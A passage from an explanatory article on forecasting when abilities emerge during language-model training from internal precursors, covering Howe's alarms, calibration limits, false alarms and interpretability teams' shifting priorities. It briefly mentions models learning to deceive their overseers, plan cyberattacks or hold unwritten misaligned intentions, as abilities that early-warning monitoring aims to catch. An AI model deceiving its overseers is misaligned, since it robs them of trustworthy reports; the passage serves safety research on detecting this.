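| Jones and colleagues | Highest risk among many queries | No | Up to 1,000 times as many queries | Only on held-out queries |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Length of tasks that models can complete | No | Months or longer, if the trend holds | Later models can test it |

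Most of these methods address different questions from Howe's, which is the only one that predicts when a change will happen within a particular training run. Researchers have made forecasts for a larger model only with the output-based methods. Nobody has yet used an internal precursor measured in small models to predict when an ability would appear in a much larger one, then trained that model to test the prediction.

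### What blocks use at the frontier

If Howe's fraction held at the scale of a leading model, such an alarm would go off around day 51 of training for an ability that would appear on day 60. Nine days would be enough to pause the run and test the model, but the developer would have to overcome several obstacles to get that warning.

The main difficulty is that researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that matter for safety. They can explain induction much more precisely than how a model comes to deceive its overseers or plan a cyberattack, and these abilities may draw on many mechanisms at once. Howe notes that his benchmark can only score precursors that someone has already proposed.

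Leading developers also train each large model only once. Howe needed 15 runs to set the width of his first forecast range, and 80 to find the rule that held across recipes. A developer could calibrate an alarm on small models, but in a large model the alarm may come at a different fraction of the way to the behavioural change. A single large run also could not show how often the forecast is right.

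False alarms are even harder to measure, because no leading developer has published a matching model in which a dangerous ability could not form. Howe considers a library of such blocked runs the most practical step developers could take. A partial precedent is work by O'Brien and colleagues, described by Barez and colleagues, that filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The aim was prevention, but an alarm for that knowledge should not go off in those runs. A good library would also need blocked runs in which the precursor forms for some other reason.

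Developers also change the data, architecture and learning rate between model generations, and Howe's grokking alarms failed after changes of this kind. His rule for induction still worked after several such changes, but these were made one or two at a time, and a new generation may change everything at once. The developer would have to recalibrate the alarm after each major change, ideally with new blocked runs.

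Changing research priorities may worsen the shortage of known precursors. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without visible reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

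The new priorities still include anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment. Better tools for reading internal activity could reveal unwanted behaviour soon after it starts, which in Howe's terms would be a nowcast. To make a forecast, someone has to work out which structure forms first. Work of that kind on finished models made the induction alarm possible.
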